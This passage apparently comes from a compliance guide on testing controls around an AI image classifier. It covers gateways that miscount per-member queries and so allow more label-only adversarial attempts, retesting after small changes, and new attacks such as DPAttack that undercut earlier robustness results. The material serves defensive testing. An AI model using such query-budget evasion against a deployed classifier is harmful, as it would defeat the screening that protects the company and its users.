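METR's stolen key shows how much the difference between recording a control's settings and testing the control can matter. A record of the server's login settings from the day of installation would have been accurate but no help, while a daily request without a login would have revealed that the server had stopped requiring one.

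Evidence in one row can also depend on a control in another. Suppose the screening company measured 87 percent robust accuracy against members with 300 queries a month. It later finds that three gateway machines each keep their own count, so a member can upload 30 photos a day, or 900 a month. The extra queries could get many more photos through, so the company has to fix the limit or repeat the attack with 900 queries, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

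### Deciding when to test again

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The logging draft uses this term for a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a different purpose. A provider that retrains every month should therefore describe the retraining, the tests and the pass mark in advance. Retraining within those limits shouldn't count as a substantial modification.

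The company should also retest after changes much smaller than a substantial modification. A new image library is unlikely to count as one, but it can change the pixels that reach the model and make an attack easier or harder. Running the full test after every such change would be slow, since it takes up to 1.06 million queries. The company could run the regression set and one short attack after each small change, and keep the full test for new models, new preprocessing and any result from these shorter checks that looks worse than the last.

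Events outside the company can also make retesting necessary. DPAttack's publication in 2026 made earlier label-only results at 20 or 50 queries look too optimistic, although the tested classifiers had not changed. A tester should therefore check for new attacks every few months. If another company hosts the classifier, the screening company should also run the regression set against it on a fixed schedule, with the host's permission, because the host may replace the model without telling its customers.
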